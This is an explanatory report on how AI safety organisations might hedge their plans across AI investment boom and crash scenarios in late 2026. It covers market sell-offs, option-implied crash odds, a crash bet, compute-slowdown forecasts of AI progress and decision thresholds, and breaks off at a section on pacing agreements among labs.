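# Hedging AI safety strategy across boom and bust scenarios

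## Booms, corrections and crashes, and where AI investment stood in December 2026

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour that their makers neither intended nor can stop. It includes technical research, testing models before release, and lobbying for laws and standards. Most of it concerns a handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Much of the industry around these companies has grown on money from investors who expect AI to earn far more than it does today. They may be right, but if they change their minds before those earnings arrive, the money will stop and safety groups' plans will no longer fit the industry.

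A safety organisation has to make commitments before it knows which of these will happen. It hires researchers for two or three years at a time, spends a whole legislative session supporting one bill, and stakes its reputation on a public account of where AI is heading. Some of these commitments are worth little if investment collapses. An agreement that lets outsiders test a lab's models loses its value once the lab can no longer pay the staff who run the tests, and a campaign for safety conditions on new data centres only matters if someone still wants to build them. Cutting back in expectation of a crash that doesn't come can do as much harm, because the organisation will be absent in the years when the labs build most.

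The decision depends on who is making it. Advocates choose which bills to support and what to say in public about the industry, and a reputation for bad forecasts is hard to lose. Funders choose how much to give away each year and where to keep the rest, which is harder when a donor's fortune consists of AI shares. Research groups choose topics that take years to produce results. Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, depend on the labs for access.

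In finance, hedging means holding something that gains value when other holdings lose it. A wheat farmer who sells part of the crop at a fixed price in spring gives up some profit in a good year to avoid ruin in a bad one. A safety organisation hedges when it puts some of its staff time, money and reputation into work that would matter in a future its main plan does not fit. This takes resources from the main plan in every year without a crash, so the right amount of hedging depends on how likely a crash is.

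### Corrections, busts and crashes

"Crash" can mean anything from an afternoon's fall in share prices to a depression, so a plan needs more precise terms. A *correction* is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent high. The term refers only to prices, so a correction can happen without companies closing or workers losing their jobs. Many corrections reverse within months.

A *sectoral bust* is a crash whose damage stays mostly within the AI and technology industries. Companies there cut investment, miss debt payments or close, while most other employers carry on. The dot-com crash came close to this pattern. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost more than three quarters of its value, but the American recession of 2001 was short and mild.

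In an *economy-wide crash*, losses spread through lenders, employment and spending to the rest of the economy. In 2008, banks that had borrowed heavily to hold American mortgages suffered crippling losses on them. Credit became scarce, and a year later one in ten American workers was unemployed.

Whether a bust in one sector becomes an economy-wide crash depends a good deal on who bears the losses. Shareholders who lose money spend less, which usually hurts shops and restaurants gradually. Lenders who lose money may have to stop lending to everyone, including firms unconnected to AI. Both shareholders and lenders have funded the AI boom. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) points out that Americans hold AI shares through their pension funds and retirement accounts, and that AI had become a large driver of an economy growing at 3.4% a year in the third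 quarter of 2026. A halt in data centre construction would therefore slow growth even if no bank failed.

### How money moves through the industry

AI companies raise money through share sales and loans. The largest single sum came on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) put the proceeds at roughly $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, the rocket and AI company (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Anthropic needed outside money. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in all of 2025, but it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, much of that through a one-off charge.

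Labs spend much of the money they raise on computing capacity. Some of the suppliers are hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet that also have profits from other businesses. Others are neoclouds, younger firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow money to fill data centres with chips that they rent out. The cloud companies buy chips from Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), and turbines, cooling equipment and electricity from many other suppliers. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

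Strong sales at Nvidia help persuade investors that demand for AI is real, so they buy more shares in labs and cloud companies, which can then afford to order more chips. This loop can also run backwards. If a lab's revenue disappoints, investors begin to doubt that it will pay for the computing it has ordered, and its suppliers' shares and bonds fall before the lab has cancelled any orders.

Neoclouds are the most exposed, because they owe interest whether or not their customers renew. The price of insuring their debt is a rough measure of the danger. On 5 November, the annual cost of five-year insurance on CoreWeave's debt reached a record 1,267.9 basis points, or about $1.27 million a year to protect $10 million, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

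None of these figures measures what AI systems can do. A share is worth the profits its owner expects to receive, marked down for the wait and the risk. In the simplest version, a company earns a profit *D* per share next year, that profit grows at a rate *g* for ever, investors demand a yearly return *r*, and the price is

*P* = *D* / (*r* − *g*).

If a company will earn $10 a share and grow 3% a year, its shares are worth $200 each to investors who want a return of 8%, but about $167 to investors who want 9%. That one-point increase cuts the price by a sixth, even if AI models are as good as before. This was a concern in late 2026, when ten-year American government bonds paid around 5% and traders expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise interest rates again in December.

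Expected profits can also fall while the technology improves. A very capable model earns its maker little if rivals sell one just as good, and a chipmaker's sales suffer if its customers cannot get permits to build data centers. Conversely, share prices might keep rising through a year of slower progress because investors are slow to notice.

Investment affects AI progress with a delay. After a crash, the trained models still exist and finished data centres keep running, perhaps under new owners who bought them cheaply, but capital for the next, larger round of construction becomes scarce. AI systems could therefore keep improving for some years while investment falls sharply, which is a *crash with continued progress*. If further progress turned out to need the data centres that nobody would now fund, the result would be a *crash with a stall*. An organisation cannot tell from share prices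 alone which of the two is happening.

### The record of 6 October and the election

On 6 October 2026 the Nasdaq Composite closed at 27,599.79, its second record in two days, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, also closed at a record. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. The market already showed signs of being lopsided. The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reported that Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi of the bank UBS had noted that fewer companies were driving the rally, and that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older index of 30 large firms, was still about 5% below its August peak.

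Four weeks later, on 3 November, the Democratic Party won both chambers of Congress and several state governorships. Data centres had been an issue in many of these races. Some winning Democrats, including the new Texas governor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised to slow AI development. Voters also decided 41 ballot measures on data centres. They backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, in addition to the 125 local moratoriums counted in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026). Five Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

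Wall Street first reacted with relief at a clear election result. The Dow rose 3% on 4 November, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.5% to 24,315, which put it in a correction, 11.9% below its record. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported losses of 9.3% at Nvidia and 17.3% at AMD. Estimates of the value lost by the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, ranged from $2.3 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

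### Why investors sold on 5 November

Investors sold partly because they expected regulation. A crash can therefore follow from policy as well as open the way to it.

On 4 November, while the Dow was having its best post-midterm day since 1982, the electricity producer Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which supplies equipment to data centres, fell 13%. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, attributed both losses to fear of moratoriums. CoreWeave also fell hard, since a slowdown in Texan permits would hurt the neoclouds before it hurt the hyperscalers, several of which gained that day. A general loss of faith in AI would probably not have produced this split, so Gioino's explanation is better supported than most next-day explanations of market moves, which are usually weak evidence. On 5 November the fall spread to chipmakers and then to the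 hyperscalers. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk.

Expected legislation was already affecting AI investment, although no legislature had yet acted on the election. The new Congress would not sit until January, and each ballot measure applied only to a single town or county.

Regulation was not the only cause. The Nasdaq had already fallen by more than 500 points four times since mid-October. Investors had been uneasy about the neoclouds' borrowing since interest rates climbed in late summer, and about whether the industry's spending would ever pay for itself. Shares in the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm fell after weak results. The fund manager Ted Parkhill told Reuters, "The market's moving from the promise of AI to the price of AI." Nobody can say how much of the 5.5% each of these caused.

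Even so, after 5 November safety advocates have to allow for the possibility that successful campaigning could help cause a crash. A crash is commonly treated as an outside event that opens a policy window, a short period in which a large change in policy becomes possible and advocates can put forward proposals they have already prepared. If campaigning helps cause the crash, strict regulation and falling investment are more likely to occur together than separate forecasts of each would suggest, and opponents of the next bill can point to losses in voters' retirement accounts.

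The voters Trapnell describes worried about water, electricity, land and noise, and investors' most specific fear was construction delays. The sell-off should not be read as a judgment on safety rules in general, since a law requiring labs to test their models before release would affect the industry's revenue differently. Gioino reports that some analysts were more hopeful and thought political resistance might deflate an AI bubble slowly enough to keep it from bursting. The hyperscalers' gains on 4 November fitted that view better than their losses a day later.

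### From mid-November to 4 December

Later falls had other triggers. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia in the second week of November, and on 16 November the Nasdaq lost another 2.5%. Nvidia then reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts expected. Its shares rose briefly and fell back. They dropped 14% on 20 November, after reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounts. They were then down more than 40% since 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). The S&P 500 and the Dow also entered corrections that day. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, to around $89, still above the offering price.

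| Close | Nasdaq Composite | Below record | S&P 500 | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 27,599.79 | – | 7,818.93 | Record closes for both indexes |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% | 7,353.73 | Investors expect limits on data centres |
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | 18.1% | 6,910.39 | Reports of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounts |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | 12.6% | 7,298.34 | Buyers return to AI shares |
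| 4 December | 24,186.78 | 12.4% | 7,297.07 | OpenAI's revenue flat; Nvidia's filing late |

The market had its best week in more than a year in the week to 27 November, but Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on course for their worst November since 2008. The recovery did not last. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.37% after reports that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue (a recent month's sales, scaled up to a year) of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) also mentions a muted response to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

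The losses on 4 December spread along the supply chain. Shares in Oracle, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reports that AMD and Broadcom each fell about 8%. Nvidia fell by a similar amount, though it also had problems of its own. Senators had questioned Huang, who was chief executive again by then, about the suspected diversion of chips, and the company was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly report.

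On that evidence, AI investment was in a correction in early December 2026, and parts of the industry were worse off. The Nasdaq was still more than 10% below its record, while the S&P 500 had climbed back to within 7% of its October close. CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value by 5 November. But in a sectoral bust companies stop investing, and the industry had not reached that point, since Anthropic had been able to raise $81 billion during a sell-off and Nvidia had forecast record sales.

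Signs of an economy-wide crash were even weaker. American unemployment stood at 4%, the lowest since January 2025, and on the worst days investors moved money into government bonds and sometimes into shares of companies that sell food and household goods. But the 4 December jobs report showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000, and that unemployment fell mainly because people had left the workforce.

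In mid-November, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said that staff were modelling three futures for AI: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that pulls down share prices. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) adds that Warsh gave no signal on interest rates. The central bank cut rates as shares fell in 2001 and 2008, but on 4 December 2026, with inflation still a worry, traders saw a 95% chance that it would raise them at its meeting four days later.

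## The scenarios, their odds and the signs that tell them apart

Two questions about the next few years matter most to a safety organisation's plans: whether investment in AI holds up, and whether AI systems keep improving. If the answer to both is yes, the result is a *continued boom*. If investment falls sharply, the result is one of the two crashes already described: a crash with continued progress if AI systems keep improving, or a crash with a stall if they stop improving much for some years.

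Both kinds of crash have happened before. Many telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, yet internet traffic kept growing, partly because the cables those companies had laid were now cheap to use. AI had a smaller crash in the late 1980s, and that time progress stalled too. Companies lost interest in expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), and funding for the field stayed scarce for years.

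The remaining combination, in which investors keep spending although AI systems have stopped improving, could last a year or so, but probably not much longer. Builders would still be working through their contracts, and at first nobody would know whether a disappointing model marked a pause or an end to progress. But frontier labs lose money and raise more by promising better models, and few investors would fund another, larger training run after two or three had achieved little. Investment would also fall if AI instead became an ordinary profitable industry selling the models it already has, because it would have less need for ever larger data centres.

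A planner should replace words such as "sharply" and "much" with numbers, because people can otherwise argue afterwards about whether they apply. For example, a planner could say that investment has crashed when the yearly capital spending of the largest cloud companies is at least 30% below its peak, and that progress has stalled when it has run at less than half its earlier pace for two years. Other cut-offs would work as well, as long as the organisation picks them beforehand.

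### What option prices imply

The options market is the quickest source of odds. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. Options cost more when traders expect large price moves, so an analyst can estimate the size of those expected moves from an option's price. This estimate, the *implied volatility*, is roughly the standard deviation of the share's return over a year.

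In 2024 Nvidia's implied volatility was about 60%. Suppose that share prices follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. The chance that a share ends a period of *T* years below half its starting price is then

*P* = Φ( [ln 0.5 − (*r* − *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) ),

where *σ* is the volatility, *r* is the yearly interest rate and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For one year, a volatility of 0.6 and an interest rate of 5%, ln 0.5 is −0.693 and the term in round brackets is −0.13, so the top line comes to −0.563. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.94, and about 17% of a bell curve lies below that point. With *r* at zero the answer would be 20%, and with *r* at 11% it would be 15%. "About 15%" is as much precision as the method supports.

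The same calculation gives very different results at different times in 2026. AlphaQuery's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (2026) lists Nvidia's implied volatility as 34.3% on 2 April. Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Volatility Skew* (2026) lists it as 57.1% on 6 November, the day after the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) IV/HV History* (2026) lists it as 72.2% on 20 November, when Nvidia's chief executive was gone and its accounts were in question.

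| Date | Implied volatility | Chance of standing below half after a year | Chance of touching half during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 60% | 17% | 31% |
| 2 April 2026 | 34.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 6 November 2026 | 57.1% | 15% | 28% |
| 20 November 2026 | 72.2% | 25% | 44% |

All four rows use an interest rate of 5%. The fourth column is higher than the third because a share's price can halve in spring and recover by winter. A donor who must sell shares on a fixed date needs the third column, and one who could be forced to sell at any time needs the fourth.

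The estimate rose about tenfold in under eight months, so one day's figure is a weak basis for a three-year plan. Some of the rise would not last, because volatility usually jumps after bad news and then fades. AlphaQuery's 72.2% covers only the next 30 days, so applying it to a whole year probably overstates the danger. Option sellers also charge extra for bearing risk, which raises the figure. Options Analysis Suite compares the 72.2% with the 69.8% volatility that Nvidia's shares had shown over the previous 20 trading days. But the estimate could also understate the danger, because real share prices make extreme moves more often than a lognormal curve allows.

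Two people who talk about "a 50% crash" may also mean different events because they are measuring from different starting points. On 20 November, Nvidia was already more than 40% below its October record. A 50% fall from that price would leave it about 70% below the record, whereas a further fall of about 17% would leave it 50% below the record.

The calculation also leaves out most of what a safety organisation wants to know, such as whether cloud companies will cancel orders and what AI models will be able to do. It concerns only Nvidia, whose shares can fall because of a scandal or a stronger competitor. The shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022, and AI research did not stall either time. The 2022 fall ended in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

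### Forecasts of a crash, and a $25,000 bet

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser who wants to restrict AI companies and writes under a first name only, is one of the few people who have put a number on a crash and bet money on it. In April 2025, Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, described the industry as a late-stage bubble, "most likely to pop by 2027". OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, cheap rival models threatened their prices, and OpenAI was buying computing capacity from CoreWeave, which was deep in debt.

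Ellen then looked for someone to bet against, offering odds of one to seven in *If there turns out not to be an AI crash*. At those odds, a bet on a crash breaks even if the chance of one is 12.5%. Ellen had elsewhere guessed 40% for 2025 alone, though without exact criteria. Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, agreed to pay Ellen $25,000 if AI crashed by the end of 2026, and Ellen agreed to pay $5,000 if it didn't. These odds were less generous to Ellen, raising the break-even chance to about 17%.

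Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed that a crash meant at least two of these three events:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 comes in below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 comes in below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen gave this about a 25% chance, which made the bet worth $2,500 on average (a quarter of $25,000, less three quarters of $5,000). Abramovitch gave it about 4%, mostly because fraud or internal turmoil might bring down one of the companies, and at that probability the bet was worth $3,800 on average to Abramovitch. Ellen later lowered the estimate to 12.5%, which meant an average loss of $1,250, but kept to the commitment.

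In early 2026, long before the bet's deadline, a reader of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* pointed out that its criteria could no longer be met. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14 billion by February 2026. Both companies had also passed the 2026 thresholds within about two months. Abramovitch agreed and asked Ellen for payment.

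This outcome clearly refuted the forecast that customers would desert the labs, but it is much weaker evidence about investment. Ellen had expected the crash to come "on the investment side", with subscriptions mostly holding up, and had first proposed criteria such as a 30% threshold for venture-capital deals in AI or a valuation of Anthropic below $30 billion. Abramovitch wanted to exclude falls that interest rates or tariffs might cause. Other measures were flawed because a lab can raise a small extra round whenever it likes, and executives may refuse to sell shares at a lower price. The two settled on revenue because the figures were public and easy to check.

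The sell-offs of late 2026 came nowhere near meeting the bet's definition of a crash. Nvidia's shares fell by more than 40% in a quarter when its total revenue was $115.8 billion, over ten times the threshold that the bettors had set for its data-centre business. Abramovitch would still have won even if CoreWeave had gone bankrupt and work on every new data centre had stopped. Ellen's broader forecast of a crash by 2029 remains open.

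Other forecasts are few and informal. In a comment on Remmelt's first post, Knight Lee gave a 25% chance of a cascading crash and a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AI reached human level. Around April 2026, a play-money prediction market, *Will there be an AI bubble*, stood at 65%, but its question was whether economists would come to agree that markets had significantly overvalued AI companies at some point in the decade. Economists could agree on that after a slow decline in prices without a crash, or fail to agree after a bad crash. One trader on the same page put the chance of a general AI bubble by 2030 at 15% or less. These estimates differ mostly because the questions differ, so averaging them would be a mistake.

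### How less investment affects AI progress

An estimate of the chance that investment collapses still has to be split between the two kinds of crash. The split depends on how much AI progress comes from growth in *compute*, the amount of calculation labs can buy to train models and run experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit answer. It measures AI ability by the *time horizon*, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent succeeds at 50% of the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute also grew exponentially over those years, and the paper's forecasting model links the two.

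It starts from two assumptions. The time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *A* for the quality of the algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*.

Here *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*. That rate is constant only if *E*^*λ* and *A*^*β* grow equally fast, so algorithms eventually grow at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of experimental compute.

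Now let *γ* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *AC* rises by 1%. If labs keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at one rate, *g*, and

growth rate of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*)*g*.

Since the time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, progress is proportional to compute growth. If compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

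Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the points should lie on straight lines with the same slope, and they nearly did. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks, and 95% after correcting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. Whitfill and colleagues do not treat the result as decisive, because they tested only two families.

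The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which grow at about the old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI agents reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as under the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. For example, suppose each doubling takes seven months at first, and the pace halves after the fifth. Ten doublings then take 105 months instead of 70, a delay of about three years. Fifteen take 175 months instead of 105, a delay of almost six years.

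These delays follow from a lab's spending plans in a good year, with no crash in them, so a collapse in funding would presumably bring a longer delay. But the formula should not be pushed to the point where compute stops growing. It would then predict no growth in ability at all, whereas the assumptions behind it predict a gradual slowdown. If experimental compute is frozen, the growth rate of algorithms after *t* years is

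*g*(*t*) = *g*₀ / (1 + *β* *g*₀ *t*),

where *g*₀ is the rate at the start. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Taking *β* as 1 for illustration, the pace would drop to about 1.9-fold a year after ten months and to 1.4-fold after two and a half years. A lab in that position would still release better models for some time, each a smaller step than the last.

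The model also assumes that the bottleneck for research is compute, not human or AI labour. That rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software so fast that progress accelerates on existing hardware. The assumption becomes less plausible as labs hand more of their research to AI agents. The main result still holds in an appendix that adds labour to the equations, provided labour and compute slow down together. That condition would fit a lab that lays off staff as it loses computing capacity, but might not fit one that replaces its staff with agents.

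### Takeoff on a tenth of the compute

To predict what would happen if compute shrank during *takeoff*, forecasters' term for the period when AI systems are taking over AI research, a forecasting model needs to separate the compute a lab has already used from the compute it can still use. A lab that loses nine tenths of its chips keeps the models it has trained. But a new algorithm does not improve training runs that are already finished, so the lab must use more compute to benefit from it.

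Let *K* be a lab's accumulated training, with each year's compute weighted by that year's software efficiency. *K* grows by *TS* a year, where *T* is the lab's current training capacity and *S* is software efficiency. Progress, measured as the growth rate of *K*, is *TS*/*K*. When *T* falls to a tenth of its previous level, progress does too. Progress then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while *K* barely grows. The recovery ends when *K* and *S* grow at the same rate.

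The total slowdown *N* follows from comparing two labs at the same level of ability, one with all its compute and one with a tenth. The poorer lab runs fewer experiments, which slows its software by a factor of 10^*λ*. It also needs better software to reach the same *K* with fewer chips, by a factor of 10/*N*, and that better software is harder to find. Together these give *N* = 10^*λ* × (10/*N*)^*β*, or

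*N* = 10^((*λ* + *β*)/(1 + *β*)).

If new ideas do not get harder to find (*β* = 0), the slowdown is just the loss of research effort. If they get harder to find very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.8, it is about a factor of six. Simulations that draw the uncertain quantities from a range of estimates also have a median of about six, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. At a factor of six, a stretch of takeoff that would have lasted six months would last three years.

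That comparison is with a lab whose compute stays constant. The slowdown would be greater compared with a lab whose compute keeps growing, as in a continued boom. More importantly, an ordinary crash doesn't destroy nine tenths of the world's AI chips. One bankrupt lab could lose that share of its compute, but the chips would go to someone else. The figure of six therefore fits a treaty, a war or a single lab's collapse better than a market crash.

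### Committed construction and cheap chips

Much of the compute for the next few years is already on order. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Buying chips takes around six months, while building an ordinary data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Projects that are nearly finished when a crash begins will mostly open, because the remaining cost is small compared with what the owners have already spent.

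Long lead times also slow investment in good years. Investors prefer to build in steps and see what each one earns before they pay for the next, and larger steps take longer to show results. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if the trend at the time continued, but that lead times would delay it until around 2035. Some slowdown was therefore likely even if the boom continued. Labs can hide a slowdown for a year or two by shifting compute from other uses to training, so results can stay impressive well after investment slows.

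A crash would also make existing chips cheaper. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Remmelt Ellen, argued that labs can cut their spending on training at short notice, while the data centres that serve customers need years of use to pay for themselves. The cloud companies would bear most of the loss, and the labs could rent their surplus cheaply. Ellen agreed, and worried that researchers with cheap chips and no investors to please might invent more efficient designs. The chips would last at least three years. Another commenter warned instead of a loop in which slower progress scares off investors, the labs cut costs, and progress slows further.

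Nesov's argument works if weak demand causes the crash, but much less well if construction limits do, as investors feared in November 2026. In that case, the industry has too few data centres, so the existing ones keep their value and a lab without money can't rent them cheaply. A crash that began with moratoriums would therefore be more likely to slow AI systems down than one that began with disappointing profits, even if share prices fell by the same amount.

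The evidence suggests that AI systems would keep improving for another one to three years after a fall in investment, though at a declining pace. If progress stalled soon after a crash, the cause would more likely be technical, with investors leaving because models had stopped improving. Progress that continues after a crash may still stall after a few years without new construction, so a safety organisation that survives the first year should not assume that later years will look the same.

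### Rough odds for planning

A planner can now multiply the estimated chance that investment crashes within the planning period by the estimated chance that progress stalls if it does.

For the two years to the end of 2028, a volatility of 60% implies about a 30% chance that Nvidia ends the period at less than half its starting price. Investment might hold up through such a fall, as it largely did in earlier ones. Investment might also drop by 30% without Nvidia halving, because the neoclouds depend so heavily on debt. A 25% chance of an investment crash seems reasonable. If a quarter of such crashes bring a stall within the period, the odds are about 75% for a continued boom, 19% for a crash with continued progress and 6% for a crash with a stall. The 75% includes a few points for the short-lived case in which investment holds up although progress has stopped.

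These numbers are judgements, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. Someone who puts the chance of an investment crash at 15%, and thinks one in ten such crashes would bring a stall, gets 1.5% for a crash with a stall. Someone who chooses 40% and one in two gets 20%. The ordering is more stable than the figures, since a crash with continued progress is at least as likely as a crash with a stall under all three sets of assumptions. The estimates are too imprecise to support a plan that makes sense if the chance of a crash with a stall is 6% but fails if it is 20%.

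### Warning signs

Share prices move first but are the least informative sign. Five slower signs give better evidence, though most bear only on money or only on AI abilities. The thresholds below are examples, which an organisation should adapt to its own commitments.

| Sign | Evidence about money | Evidence about abilities | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab revenue | Strong: revenue pays for compute and reassures lenders | Weak: price competition can cut revenue while models improve | Revenue falls for two quarters in a row at two frontier labs |
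| Capital spending | Strong: it is the investment itself | Delayed: less compute arrives one to three years later | The largest cloud companies cut next year's plans by a quarter |
| Debt terms | Early: lenders often react before customers do | Almost none | A large neocloud fails to refinance a loan that falls due |
| Data-centre cancellations | Strong if owners lack money or tenants, weaker if they lack permits | Delayed, but a real limit on later training | Owners cancel a fifth of the capacity due within two years |
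| New model results | Indirect: weak results make the next fundraising harder | Strong, if several labs show the same pattern | The longest time horizon grows less than 1.8-fold in a year |

The last threshold is based on the old trend, in which time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold in a year. At half that pace, they would grow 1.8-fold. A single weak release would not be enough to show a slowdown. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a muted reception in early December 2026, but a public that expects a leap every few months may be unimpressed by steady progress, and a rival may pull ahead while one lab struggles.

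If capital spending falls and owners cancel data centres while time horizons keep growing at the usual pace, the scenario is a crash with continued progress. If time horizons also flatten across several labs for more than a year, it is probably a crash with a stall. Weak model results alongside strong capital spending suggest the unstable combination, and the organisation should expect spending to fall next.

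### Fixing thresholds in advance

An organisation should write down its thresholds for action while business is good, because in a falling market, staff who always expected a crash will be too quick to conclude that one has begun, and staff whose projects depend on the boom will want to wait. For each threshold, it should record the measure, the source of the figure, the level that triggers action, how long the measure must stay there, who checks it and what the organisation will then do.

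The right level depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *C* be the cost of changing plans for a crash that doesn't come, and *L* the extra loss from standing still when one does. Changing plans is worthwhile when the chance *p* of a crash satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose that pausing new hires for three months loses one unit of work if the boom continues, but saves four if it ends, by avoiding salaries that nobody will fund. The pause makes sense once the chance of a crash passes 20%. Closing a research programme might lose three units if the boom continues and save two if it ends, so it makes sense only above 60%. An organisation can therefore take small, reversible steps in response to fast but noisy signs such as debt terms. It should wait for evidence from capital spending and cancellations before taking steps that are hard to undo, even though companies report these figures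 only months later.

November 2026 provides a good example of a false alarm. On the afternoon of 17 November, Nvidia's shares were at $153.01, 36% below their October record (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Reports in About an Hour. Options Price an 8.5% Move*). An interim chief executive was about to present the first results since Jensen Huang's resignation. Option traders expected the shares to move 7% to 8.5% in either direction, compared with an average of 4% after the previous eight reports. Yet analysts expected revenue to have grown by 13.5% in three months, to $109.15 billion, and the actual figure was higher.

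An organisation whose only rule was "act if Nvidia falls by a third" would have changed its plans that week. The rule's value depends on how often such falls happen without a crash. Suppose Nvidia falls by a third in nine out of ten investment crashes, but also in four out of ten two-year periods without one. A fall would then raise a 25% chance of a crash to 43%, which would justify the hiring pause but not closing the research programme. Now suppose the largest cloud companies cut their plans by a quarter in eight out of ten crashes, but in only one out of 20 two-year periods without one. Such cuts would raise the same 25% to 84%, which would justify both steps.

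By 17 November no such cut had followed, and two days later investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. In early December the share-price signal was still a false alarm about investment, though it could prove to have been early. An organisation that had paused hiring in response would have lost a few weeks' work. Any organisation that pauses hiring should set an end date at the same time, because otherwise the pause can last through most of a boom.

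## Choosing interventions by the scenario in which they pay off

Some safety work has an effect only while labs have plenty of money and are eager to build. This makes it a *specialised bet*, an intervention that works well in one scenario and poorly in the others. A *robust option* works reasonably well in every scenario, though it may not be the best choice in any of them. To tell the two apart, an organisation has to ask what each kind of work depends on and whether a crash would take that away.

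### Agreements among the labs

Labs sometimes promise to do more for safety than the law requires. The most ambitious promise is *pacing*, which means slowing the development of the most capable AI models by agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in an essay on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

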